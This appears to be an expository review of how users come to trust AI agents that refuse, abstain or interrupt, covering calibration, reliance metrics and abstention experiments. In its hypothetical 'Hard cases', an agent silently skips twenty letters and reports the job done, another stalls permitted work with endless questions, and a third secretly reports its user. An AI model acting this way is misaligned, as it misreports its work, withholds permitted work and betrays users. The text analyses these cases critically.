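# Trust in AI agents that refuse or interrupt: how users come to rely on them, and when that reliance is justified

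## Trust, reliance and the ways an agent can stop

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions or gives answers on a person's behalf, with some choice about how. Coding agents edit files and run programs; office agents read mail, fill in spreadsheets and send messages. An agent may refuse a request, or interrupt the work with a question, a request for approval or a warning. Each of these is called a *stop* here. Stops take up the user's time and may also change how much she trusts the agent and how closely she checks its work. Two older bodies of research are relevant: human factors, which studies how people work with machines, and the philosophy of trust.

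In a hypothetical but ordinary session, the bookkeeper of a small charity asks an office agent to merge two lists of donors, remove the duplicates, find home addresses for donors who left none, and write everyone a thank-you letter. During the merge, the agent asks whether two people called Maria Jensen, with different email addresses, are the same donor, and the bookkeeper answers. It asks her permission before deleting 214 rows from a shared file, and she agrees. It then declines to search for the missing addresses because its rules forbid compiling private details about people who chose not to supply them. It finishes the rest, and an hour after she started, the bookkeeper has 600 letters ready to send.

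She can now read all 600 letters, read a few, or send them unread. The stops interrupted her other work three times, and she may be annoyed about the addresses. The stops may also have given her some evidence about the letters. An agent that noticed the two Maria Jensens has probably taken some care over the merge. Its refusal to look up addresses isn't evidence about the merge either way.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

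Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if the agent fails. The agent can be a machine or a human. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending the letters unread or letting the deletion run without looking at the rows. Lee and See connect the two with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances permit.

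Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition Lee and See call the most widely used, treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on models of trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing one's attitude against the risk one perceives. So the bookkeeper may think equally well of her agent in both cases but send the thank-you letters unread and check every line of a tax return.

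Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill also affect what she does. Anyone who equates trust with behaviour will mistake those effects for changes in trust. The bookkeeper might think the agent careless but still rely on it, sending its letters unread because they have to leave by five o'clock. Her colleague, who thinks the agent excellent, might not rely on it because the charity requires a second reader for all outgoing mail, so he reads every letter. Lee and See's own examples include operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

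The difference between trust and reliance affects how to interpret the evidence. A log in which a user approves every action records her reliance, but she may have approved out of confidence, haste or boredom. A questionnaire measures her trust without showing what she will do at the end of a working day. Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See point out. A user might read ten letters out of 600, and this kind of partial checking is probably the usual case for many users.

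### Trustworthiness, misuse and disuse

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. For automation, Lee and See equate it with capability, meaning how well the system does what the operator needs. A user whose trust matches that capability has *calibrated* trust.

Whether trust is warranted is a separate question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes two senses of "warranted". Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. If the agent has merged fifty lists without a mistake, the bookkeeper has good evidence for trusting it with the next one. If it has a flaw that only the next list exposes, her trust was justified but not well-grounded. Trust can also be well-grounded without being justified. Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, observes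 that a person can trust someone trustworthy by luck, in which case the trust succeeds in a limited sense even though the person had no good reason for it. The same is true of a user who never checks an agent's work when the agent happens to be good.

Human factors researchers use terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the two ways reliance goes wrong. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. (In AI policy, the same word usually means use for harmful ends.) *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They add a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with it.

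Lee and See give examples of both failures. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. How readily an agent stops could plausibly push users towards either failure. An agent that seldom stops may leave its user feeling safe when she is not. One that stops over trivial matters may lead her to do the work herself or to approve everything without reading it.

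### Five kinds of stop

Stops differ in their cause and in what they require of the user. The examples below come from the charity's session or from small variations on it.

| Stop | Why the agent stops | What the user has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | It lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer or act | Find out elsewhere, or do without | It cannot tell which of two donation totals is right |
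| Policy refusal | A rule or ethical standard forbids the request, whatever the agent's ability | Drop the step, change it, or do it by other means | It will not search for private addresses |
| Clarification question | The request leaves open something the user can settle | Supply the missing information | Are the two Maria Jensens one donor? |
| Permission prompt | A particular action needs approval first | Approve or reject that action | May it delete 214 rows? |
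| Warning | Something looks wrong, or may go wrong | Judge whether the problem is real, then act or dismiss it | Forty donations carry dates in the future |

Abstentions and policy refusals are refusals because the agent leaves a step undone. Questions, prompts and warnings are interruptions, and the work can usually continue once the user has dealt with them.

A user who confuses the two kinds of refusal will draw the wrong lesson. If the bookkeeper thinks the agent refused the address search because it lacked the skill, she may stop giving it searches that it does well. If she thinks it abstained because of a rule, she may reword her request until it answers, and that answer may be a guess.

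Users can easily confuse permission prompts with warnings. A warning is supposed to depend on the case at hand, but an agent may request approval for every deletion, including plainly correct ones, because its settings require it. Such a prompt is poor evidence that a particular deletion is risky.

Lee and See sort the information behind people's trust in automation into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). An abstention bears most directly on performance. A user can learn something about process from a well-chosen question, because it shows that the agent distinguishes cases she would want it to distinguish. A policy refusal bears on purpose, because it shows that the agent's makers gave it aims besides serving her. They also report, from studies of trust between people,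 that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. A user who knows only that the agent has worked so far may therefore react strongly to its first refusal.

A user interrupting the agent is different from all of these. When the bookkeeper halts the merge halfway because she dislikes the look of it, her decision is evidence about her trust and attention, whereas a halt by the agent gives her evidence about the agent. Logging both simply as pauses mixes the two kinds of evidence.

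### Hard cases

Some behaviour does not fit the table neatly. Suppose the agent writes letters to 580 donors, skips twenty whose records contain a word on a list of forbidden terms, and reports the job as done. Classified by its cause, this is a policy refusal, but the bookkeeper sees no stop, so she will rely on the result as if it were complete. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) helps explain what is wrong here. She argues that trusting someone with a task means leaving them some discretion over how to do it and trusting them not to mislead you about how they used it. If the agent had openly refused to write the twenty letters, the bookkeeper could have dealt with them in a few minutes. Because it hid the refusal, she lacks the information she needed to decide what to check, and may not notice a problem until a donor complains.

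Sometimes a separate program, a filter, screens the agent's actions. If the language model inside the agent issues the command to delete 214 rows and the filter blocks it, the bookkeeper can treat this as a policy refusal by the agent, because she deals with the whole product. But she would be wrong to conclude that the model is cautious about deletions, since another product that runs the same model without the filter would delete the rows. Lee and See allow for this by distinguishing trust in a whole system from trust in one of its parts or modes.

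An agent can also refuse by asking questions. If it responds to a request by asking about the format, then the audience, then the tone, and never produces the document, its three interruptions amount to a refusal. A question is effectively a refusal when no answer would let the work go forward. This wastes more of the user's time than a plain no, because she has to answer each question before she finds out. She can hardly tell from a single question whether the agent will go on to do the work, so she has to learn the difference from repeated experience.

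### Can a refusal betray the user?

So far trust has meant an attitude one can have towards a machine, which many philosophers would call mere reliance. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will rather than on their habits or fear. Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they can count on the security guards to deter poisoners even after they have stopped trusting anyone. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, likewise relied on him without trusting him. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

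On this account the bookkeeper relies on her agent much as she relies on an alarm clock, unless software can bear her good will. But Baier counts firms among the things people can trust, so a user might trust the company behind the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes well-known problems with the good-will view. People seem to trust strangers without assuming that those strangers bear them good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. On Katherine Hawley's alternative view, described in the same entry, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. A company that advertises an agent for merging lists has arguably taken on such a commitment. Critics reply that commitments can be implicit or unwelcome, which makes it hard to know what one may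 expect.

Jones sets a more demanding standard. She understands trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. Rivers, tools and other things that cannot respond to that fact can only be reliable. It is debatable whether an agent that reads "I need this by five" and changes its plan is responsive in her sense. Researchers can run experiments on automation without settling this, because the attitude Lee and See call trust does not require good will.

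Even if users can trust agents in the fuller sense, a refusal rarely betrays them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022) takes up Baier's distinction between letting someone down and betraying them, which later writers tended to blur. A getaway driver who fails to bring a fast car lets the gang down. If she tells the police about the plan, she betrays the gang, because membership required loyalty against outsiders. By that standard, the agent's refusal to run the address search only disappoints the bookkeeper, or lets her down if the product's maker had led her to count on the search. An agent that secretly reported her to a third party would come closer to betrayal, but whether it betrayed her would still depend partly on whether anyone had given her reason to think it was on her side against others. Her complaint would be weaker if published rules put the law or donors' privacy above her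 wishes.

Refusing can be the trustworthy thing to do. Baier holds that where trust is proper, the trusted party has had some chance to accept or reject it and to warn the truster if it is unacceptable. In her example, a parent sends a child to post a letter, and the child finds the mailbox sealed. The parent trusts the child to bring the letter back rather than leave it on the ledge or wander off in search of another box. Going too far also breaks trust, as when a well-meaning babysitter in another of her examples paints the nursery purple. Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, makes avoiding unfulfilled commitments the core of trustworthiness, which typically means turning down new ones. She acknowledges that people who decline commitments make things harder for those around them and can seem ungenerous.

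Each stop also inconvenienced the bookkeeper, whether or not it was right. How useful it is to her depends partly on whether it helps her decide which of the 600 letters to read. A question about the two Maria Jensens can help if the agent asks when it is unsure and proceeds when it is not. If it asks about every pair of names, she learns nothing from being asked. So it matters what users learn from stops, and whether stops lead them to rely on the agent where they should.

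## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Miscalibrated trust either exceeds the system's capability, which Lee and See call overtrust, or falls short of it, which they call distrust. They add two properties, resolution and specificity, because a user can be right about an agent overall but wrong about each piece of its work.

*Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a user trusts an excellent agent and a bad one about equally. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A user with high functional specificity trusts each function according to how well it works. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes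 in capability as well as the long-run record.

Suppose the charity's agent does twenty jobs in a month. It merges ten donor lists correctly, but it gets ten conversions of foreign donations into local currency wrong because it uses last year's exchange rates. The bookkeeper assumes that software is good at sums and bad at names, so she gives each conversion a 90% chance of being right and each merge a 10% chance. Her average expectation is 50%, which matches the agent's success rate. But she makes the wrong decision about all twenty jobs, because she accepts the ten wrong conversions unchecked and spends her time checking the ten correct merges.

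She is calibrated about the agent as a whole but badly miscalibrated about each of its two functions. A colleague who gives every job a 50% chance has the same average but no resolution, meaning that his estimates don't separate the jobs likely to succeed from those likely to fail. He has no reason to treat a merge differently from a conversion, so he will check either everything or nothing, and half of his decisions about checking will be wrong either way. A claim that users are calibrated therefore means little unless we know which jobs it averages over.

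### When to rely without checking

Whether to check a result depends on how likely it is to be right, but also on what a check costs and what an error costs. Let *p* be the chance that the result is right, *c* the cost of checking it, and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that a check finds every error and that fixing one costs nothing extra. Checking then costs *c* every time. Relying costs nothing when the result is right and *L* when it is wrong, which averages (1 − *p*)*L*. Relying is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or:

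*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose checking a merged donor record takes the bookkeeper 2 minutes, and an undetected error takes her 15 minutes to apologize for and correct. The threshold is then 1 − 2/15, or about 87%. At *p* = 95%, she would spend an average of 45 seconds per unchecked record dealing with errors, so she should rely on the agent. At 80%, she would spend 3 minutes, so she should check. For a figure in a tax return, where an error might take ten hours to deal with, the threshold rises to 99.7%.

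Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share *d* of all errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*dL*), or about 78% with *d* = 60%. It falls even though the user has less protection, because a poor check is less worth the two minutes it takes. The errors it misses still harm her, and if *p* is low enough, she may do better not to use the agent for that job.

Often people can check an agent's work only by doing the job themselves, and they make mistakes too. If the bookkeeper gets a record right with probability *q*, she should rely on the agent when *p* > *q* − *c*/*L*. With *q* = 90% and the same costs, the threshold is about 77%. If her time were free, the rule would reduce to *p* > *q*. This is close to how He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance, as relying on a system where it is more accurate than humans.

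These rules treat each result as having its own *p*, but a user may know only the average. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. It argues that if all errors are random, a person concerned only with performance should always follow a system that does better than she does on average and never follow one that does worse. Judging case by case helps only if some errors are systematic.

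A stop can help by revealing such a pattern. Suppose 90 of 100 merged records are right. If the bookkeeper relies on all of them, she loses 150 minutes to undetected errors, and if she checks all of them, she spends 200. Suppose the agent then flags 20 records as doubtful, of which 8 are wrong, and leaves 2 errors among the other 80. Checking only the flagged records takes her 40 minutes, and the two remaining errors take another 30, for a total of 70. If the agent had flagged 20 records at random, she could expect to find 2 errors and miss 8, for a total of 160 minutes, 10 more than if she had ignored the flags and relied on every record.

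### Measuring reliance by what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes discernment with coincidence. Someone who already had the right answer and then received the same answer from the system hasn't shown that she can recognise good advice. They also see an ethical difference between a person who made a mistake because of the system's advice and one who would have made it anyway.

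They therefore borrow a procedure from research on human advisers. The participant makes a judgement, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgement. With each of the three steps either right or wrong, there are eight possible cases. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first judgement and the advice agree, and compute two rates from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

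- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the bookkeeper looks at 100 pairs of records and judges whether the two records in each pair belong to the same donor, with the agent advising her on every pair. The counts are invented.

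| First judgement | Agent's advice | Final judgement | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Not counted |

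Her relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 15, or 40%. On the simpler measure, she ended up agreeing with 72 of the agent's 80 right answers, or 90%, but she had already given 60 of those herself.

When she and the agent disagreed, she switched to its answer in 60% of the cases where it was right (12 of 20) and 60% of the cases where it was wrong (9 of 15), so she wasn't telling good advice from bad. Her two scores are 60% for switching when the agent was right and 40% for keeping her answer when it was wrong. Anyone who switches at the same rate regardless will have scores that add up to 100%, so only a higher sum is evidence that a person can tell the difference. She ended up with 78 pairs right, while the agent alone would have got 80.

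Reporting only one of the rates can therefore mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, but the results are consistent with examples making people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

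Researchers haven't settled on one method for scoring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a method based on whether the system's influence helped or harmed. The choice of method affects the results. For example, if a person and the system are both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, the first method counts this as appropriate reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the person didn't rely on the system.

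Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices or crowd workers, and 20 asked for a judgement before the advice. Asking for a judgement first is hard to do with agents that carry out whole tasks. To compute either rate for a list merge, the bookkeeper would have to merge the lists herself, and then she would hardly need the agent. A firm could ask for first judgements on a small random sample of jobs, but making them might put users on their guard.

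### Questionnaires and the gap between trust and behaviour

Questionnaires are cheaper and measure attitudes, which behaviour doesn't show directly. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust in automation and found three ways of measuring success.

Most often, researchers compared people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one and called trust calibrated if the reliable system scored higher. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this shows only that people rank the systems correctly. If one agent is right 95% of the time and another 60%, users who expect 95% and 90% rank them correctly. But at the bookkeeper's threshold of 87%, they would rely on both agents, and relying on the second would leave them worse off.

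Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. This is closer to measuring calibration, but trust that is 20 points too high everywhere can still correlate perfectly with reliability. Eighteen papers included a behavioural measure, and some of these compared what people did with an ideal. In one, participants looking for dangerous vehicles in a set of images could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images a participant should hand over at each level of reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that even in this study, a person who hands over too many images may want less work rather than trust the aid too much.

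The survey's findings fit Lee and See's idea of poor resolution. People generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but some studies found that they trusted bad systems too much and good ones too little, so their trust varied less than the systems' quality did. None of the experiments took place in the field, and few recruited experts.

Trust scores also can't be compared directly with probabilities. Nobody can say whether 5.5 on a seven-point trust scale is above 87%. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales. Participants will sort shapes on a conveyor belt and hand any share of the work to a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The paper was published before there were any results. It is also doubtful that the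 share of work handed over should generally match capability. For jobs of one kind with fixed costs, the threshold rule is to check either everything or nothing, so a user who checks a fifth of the work of an agent that is right 80% of the time is not following it.

Stated trust and behaviour agree only loosely in studies that measure both. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Lee and See describe an older experiment in which the automation's reliability was constant. Surprisingly, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

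Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, found a similar divergence between stated trust and reliance when decisions carry risk. Their qualitative review covers only six papers, and the evidence for the divergence comes from two of them. In one, after participants saw an AI system make mistakes, their reliance on it fell less than their trust ratings did. In the other, describing the situation as high-risk affected participants' stated trust in the AI more than their reliance on it. Most of the remaining papers didn't measure behaviour after an error.

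Fike and colleagues treat this mainly as a danger sign, since people may go on relying on a system they have stopped trusting. The threshold rule suggests that some of this behaviour may be reasonable. If the bookkeeper's confidence in a merge drops from 97% to 90% after an error, she should rely on the agent as much as before, but if it drops from 88% to 86%, she should start checking everything. A user can therefore look stubborn or jumpy while behaving sensibly. To tell sensible persistence from over-reliance, a researcher needs to know the agent's accuracy and the costs, which trust ratings don't measure.

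### Why refusals go uncounted

The measures of Schemmer and colleagues do not cover refusals. They count only cases in which the agent gives right or wrong advice, so both rates exclude any case in which it abstains, whether or not the refusal helped the user.

In the table above, suppose the agent had abstained on the 15 pairs where its advice was wrong and the bookkeeper's first judgement was right. If she had kept her own answers, she would have got nine more pairs right, for a total of 87. Her relative AI reliance would still be 60%, but her relative self-reliance would be undefined, because no pairs would remain from which to calculate it. If the agent had instead abstained on the 20 pairs where it was right and she was wrong, she would have lost the 12 corrections she made on its advice and got 66 right. Her relative self-reliance would still be 40%, but her relative AI reliance would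 be undefined. Neither rate shows that the first set of abstentions helped her and the second hurt her.

A measure that included abstentions would need to record the answer the agent withheld, which a researcher can often obtain by running the same request with abstention switched off. It would then count how often the withheld answer was wrong, and how often the user ended up with a right answer, a wrong one or none. It would also record what she did after the abstention, such as working out the answer herself, asking someone else, giving up, or rephrasing the question until the agent guessed. Her later behaviour matters too, because an abstention on one pair of donors may change how carefully she looks at the agent's next answer. A researcher could compute the two rates on the questions the agent did answer and compare them with the rates, on the same questions, for users whose agent never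 abstains.

Policy refusals need a different test, because whether an agent should refuse to look up private addresses doesn't depend on whether it would have found the right ones. A researcher could instead count how often users stop giving the agent permitted work after a refusal.

### What language models know and what users think they know

Many agents now run on language models, and researchers can directly compare a model's confidence in its answer with users' confidence in that answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with 301 participants. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer. Without seeing that probability, participants read the question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

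Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with *expected calibration error*. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They measured discrimination with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

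The charity's twenty jobs show why both measures are necessary. The colleague who gave every job a 50% chance has a calibration error of zero, the best possible, and an AUC of 0.5 if ties count as half. The bookkeeper, who was confident about the wrong jobs, has a calibration error of 0.9 and an AUC of zero.

The models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants' AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better, but that wouldn't explain why participants could hardly tell which answers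 were wrong.

A second set of experiments varied the wording of the model's explanations. Participants lowered their estimates when an explanation began by admitting that the model was not sure. They raised them when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Steyvers and colleagues then ran a simulation on the data they had already collected, keeping only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but in the multiple-choice experiments participants' own answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

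The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all several generations old by late 2026. Newer models are right more often, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are still more confident than accurate on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. So even a user who could read a current model's confidence perfectly would tend to rely on it too much for hard questions, which are also the ones she is least able to check. Moore did not test users, so his results don't show whether the gap between a model's confidence and users' confidence in its answers has narrowed.

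### Is calibration the right goal?

Calibration alone is a modest achievement. A user who knows that her agent is useless is perfectly calibrated and has gained nothing from the agent. Some critics go further and argue that the idea suits an older kind of machine. Research on trust assumed a high-performing machine in a well-defined task with a person supervising it, and Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that more capable and interactive AI has strained that assumption. (This is Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of Lee and See.)

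One alternative is to design for responsivity, which means making the system respond well as the situation changes. On this view, trusting is an ongoing process between a person and a system, and trying to set the user's trust at the right level neglects how the two work together and recover when something goes wrong. For example, once the bookkeeper has answered the question about the two Maria Jensens, the agent can treat similar pairs correctly. Its capability depends partly on her, so there was no fixed level for her trust to match.

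This is a fair objection to measuring trust once, at the end of an experiment, but it has less force against calibration itself. Lee and See's temporal specificity already allows for capability that changes from moment to moment, and the bookkeeper still has to decide at some point whether to send the letters unread, which depends on how likely they are to be right at that point. Responsiveness can also mislead users. An agent that accepts every correction graciously and then repeats the mistake may seem an excellent partner, and only checking its results will show that it isn't.

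Another objection concerns where trust comes from. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust warranted when it reflects what the system can do, and unwarranted when it rests on the system's reputation or human-like manner, because neither makes the system more reliable. A user who trusts an agent for its politeness may trust it the right amount by luck, but she won't notice if an update makes the agent worse but leaves it just as polite. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised users' confidence without making the answers more accurate.

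Wischnewski and colleagues are perhaps too strict about reputation. A reputation doesn't make an agent reliable, but it can be good evidence of reliability if it comes from people who checked the agent's work. Their distinction is still useful because a match between trust and accuracy doesn't show whether trust would change if the agent did. Experiments that vary reliability and measure whether trust changes can show this, but they provide little evidence about whether the level of trust is right.

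The same approach would work for stops. A researcher could give two groups of users agents that stop equally often and in identical words, but one agent would stop mostly on cases it would get wrong and the other at random. If only the first group came to use the stops to decide what to check, those users would be learning from what the stops reveal about the work. If both groups trusted their agents more and checked the same things, the stops would have raised trust without helping users decide what to check.

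## Refusing for lack of knowledge: what it should tell users and what they take from it

An agent that abstains when it is likely to be wrong gives its user fewer answers, but a larger share of them are right. Engineers call this *selective prediction*. The agent estimates its chance of being right on each question and answers only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it.

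### Trading coverage for accuracy

*Coverage* is the share of questions the agent answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the agent's estimates are informative, also lowers the error rate among its answers. Suppose the charity's agent would get 80 of 100 questions about donors right if it answered them all. It abstains on 15, including 10 it would have got wrong, so 75 of its 85 answers are right, or 88%. A second agent of equal ability abstains on 15 questions at random. On average it withholds 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so 68 of its 85 answers are right, which is still 80%.

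The two agents refuse equally often, but only the first gets more than 87% of its answers right, the threshold above which the bookkeeper should rely on answers without checking them. If she relies on all 85 of its answers, she loses 150 minutes to the ten errors, whereas checking every answer would take 170 minutes. With the second agent, she would lose 255 minutes by relying on its answers, so she should check them.

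Each further gain in accuracy usually costs more coverage. The last row of this table supposes a stricter threshold for the first agent.

| Questions refused | Questions answered | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 15 | 85 | 75 | 88% |
| 40 | 60 | 56 | 93% |

The first 15 refusals remove ten errors and five right answers. The next 25 remove only six errors, along with 19 right answers.

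How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold τ, where a right answer gains 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* > τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer gains 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

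The bookkeeper's τ would be 87%, her threshold for relying on an answer without checking it. An agent that answered only above that level would average more than 87%, so the first agent, at 88%, probably gave some answers that she should have checked.

Language models don't reliably follow such rules when a prompt includes them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' decisions to answer with the best decisions given their own stated confidence. The models kept answering even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for being right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of open models, raising the stated reward for abstaining barely changed how often they abstained. The same paper describes other 2026 work in which the wording of the prompt mattered more than the stakes. In one case, an explicit instruction about saying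 "I don't know" made a small Llama model stop answering most questions. How often a user sees refusals may therefore depend more on the wording of the agent's instructions than on the agent's knowledge.

### An experiment with 18 questions

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what users conclude from an abstention. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's response to each. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true answer and a plausible false one to every question, and they didn't tell participants which answers were false.

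One of the five groups saw no refusals, two saw two, and two saw four. Within each pair, one group saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer, and the other also saw a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The remaining answers were half true and half false, with nine of each in the group without refusals, eight of each in the groups with two, and seven of each in the groups with four.

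Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5. In all four groups that saw refusals, they were most satisfied with true answers, less with false answers and least with refusals. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so they had not simply mistaken false answers for true ones.

Giving reasons for refusals helped only when refusals were rare. A reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw two, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they saw four, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for frequent refusals. Repetition may also have played a part, since participants who saw four refusals read each reason twice, while those who saw two read each reason once. Stock phrases may become less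 satisfying when repeated, a problem that reasons specific to each question might avoid.

Even rare refusals with reasons lowered overall satisfaction. Averaged over all 18 responses, satisfaction was 3.21 in the group that received them and 3.38 in the group without refusals, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). This is almost exactly the drop one would expect from replacing two average responses with two refusals that score 1.91, so there is no sign that the refusals made people less satisfied with the other 16 responses.

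Refusals didn't affect how accurate or confident participants found the system's other answers. Overall ratings of the system, averaged over 13 items on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, also did not differ significantly between participants whose system sometimes refused and those whose system never did.

The researchers expected some people to mind refusals more than others, so they measured *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. High scorers did not dislike individual refusals any more than low scorers did. But they rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the average for the systems that did, while people with average or low scores showed no such difference. High scorers were also worse at telling true answers from false. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones,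 compared with 0.93 points for low scorers. So the users who most favour an agent that always answers may also be the least able to notice its errors.

### Did participants overlook caution, or was there none to see?

Nahar and colleagues infer that users "do not automatically recognize caution as discernment". If so, the bookkeeper would get little benefit from an agent that abstains well, because she would still check its answers as if it had abstained at random. But the experiment can't establish this, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions. Whether the system refused a question did not depend on whether it would have got it wrong, so there was no discernment for users to recognise. Half of the answers were false in every group, so a perfectly calibrated observer would have rated all five systems equally accurate, and on average participants roughly did.

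The result counts against the possibility that participants assumed from the start that a system willing to refuse must have high standards, and rated its answers higher for that reason. If many did, the effect was too small to detect or soon wore off. It might have worn off for good reason, since participants could partly tell true answers from false and were reading many false ones. The study can't distinguish people who never give a system credit for caution from people who gave it at first and withdrew it when the answers didn't deserve it.

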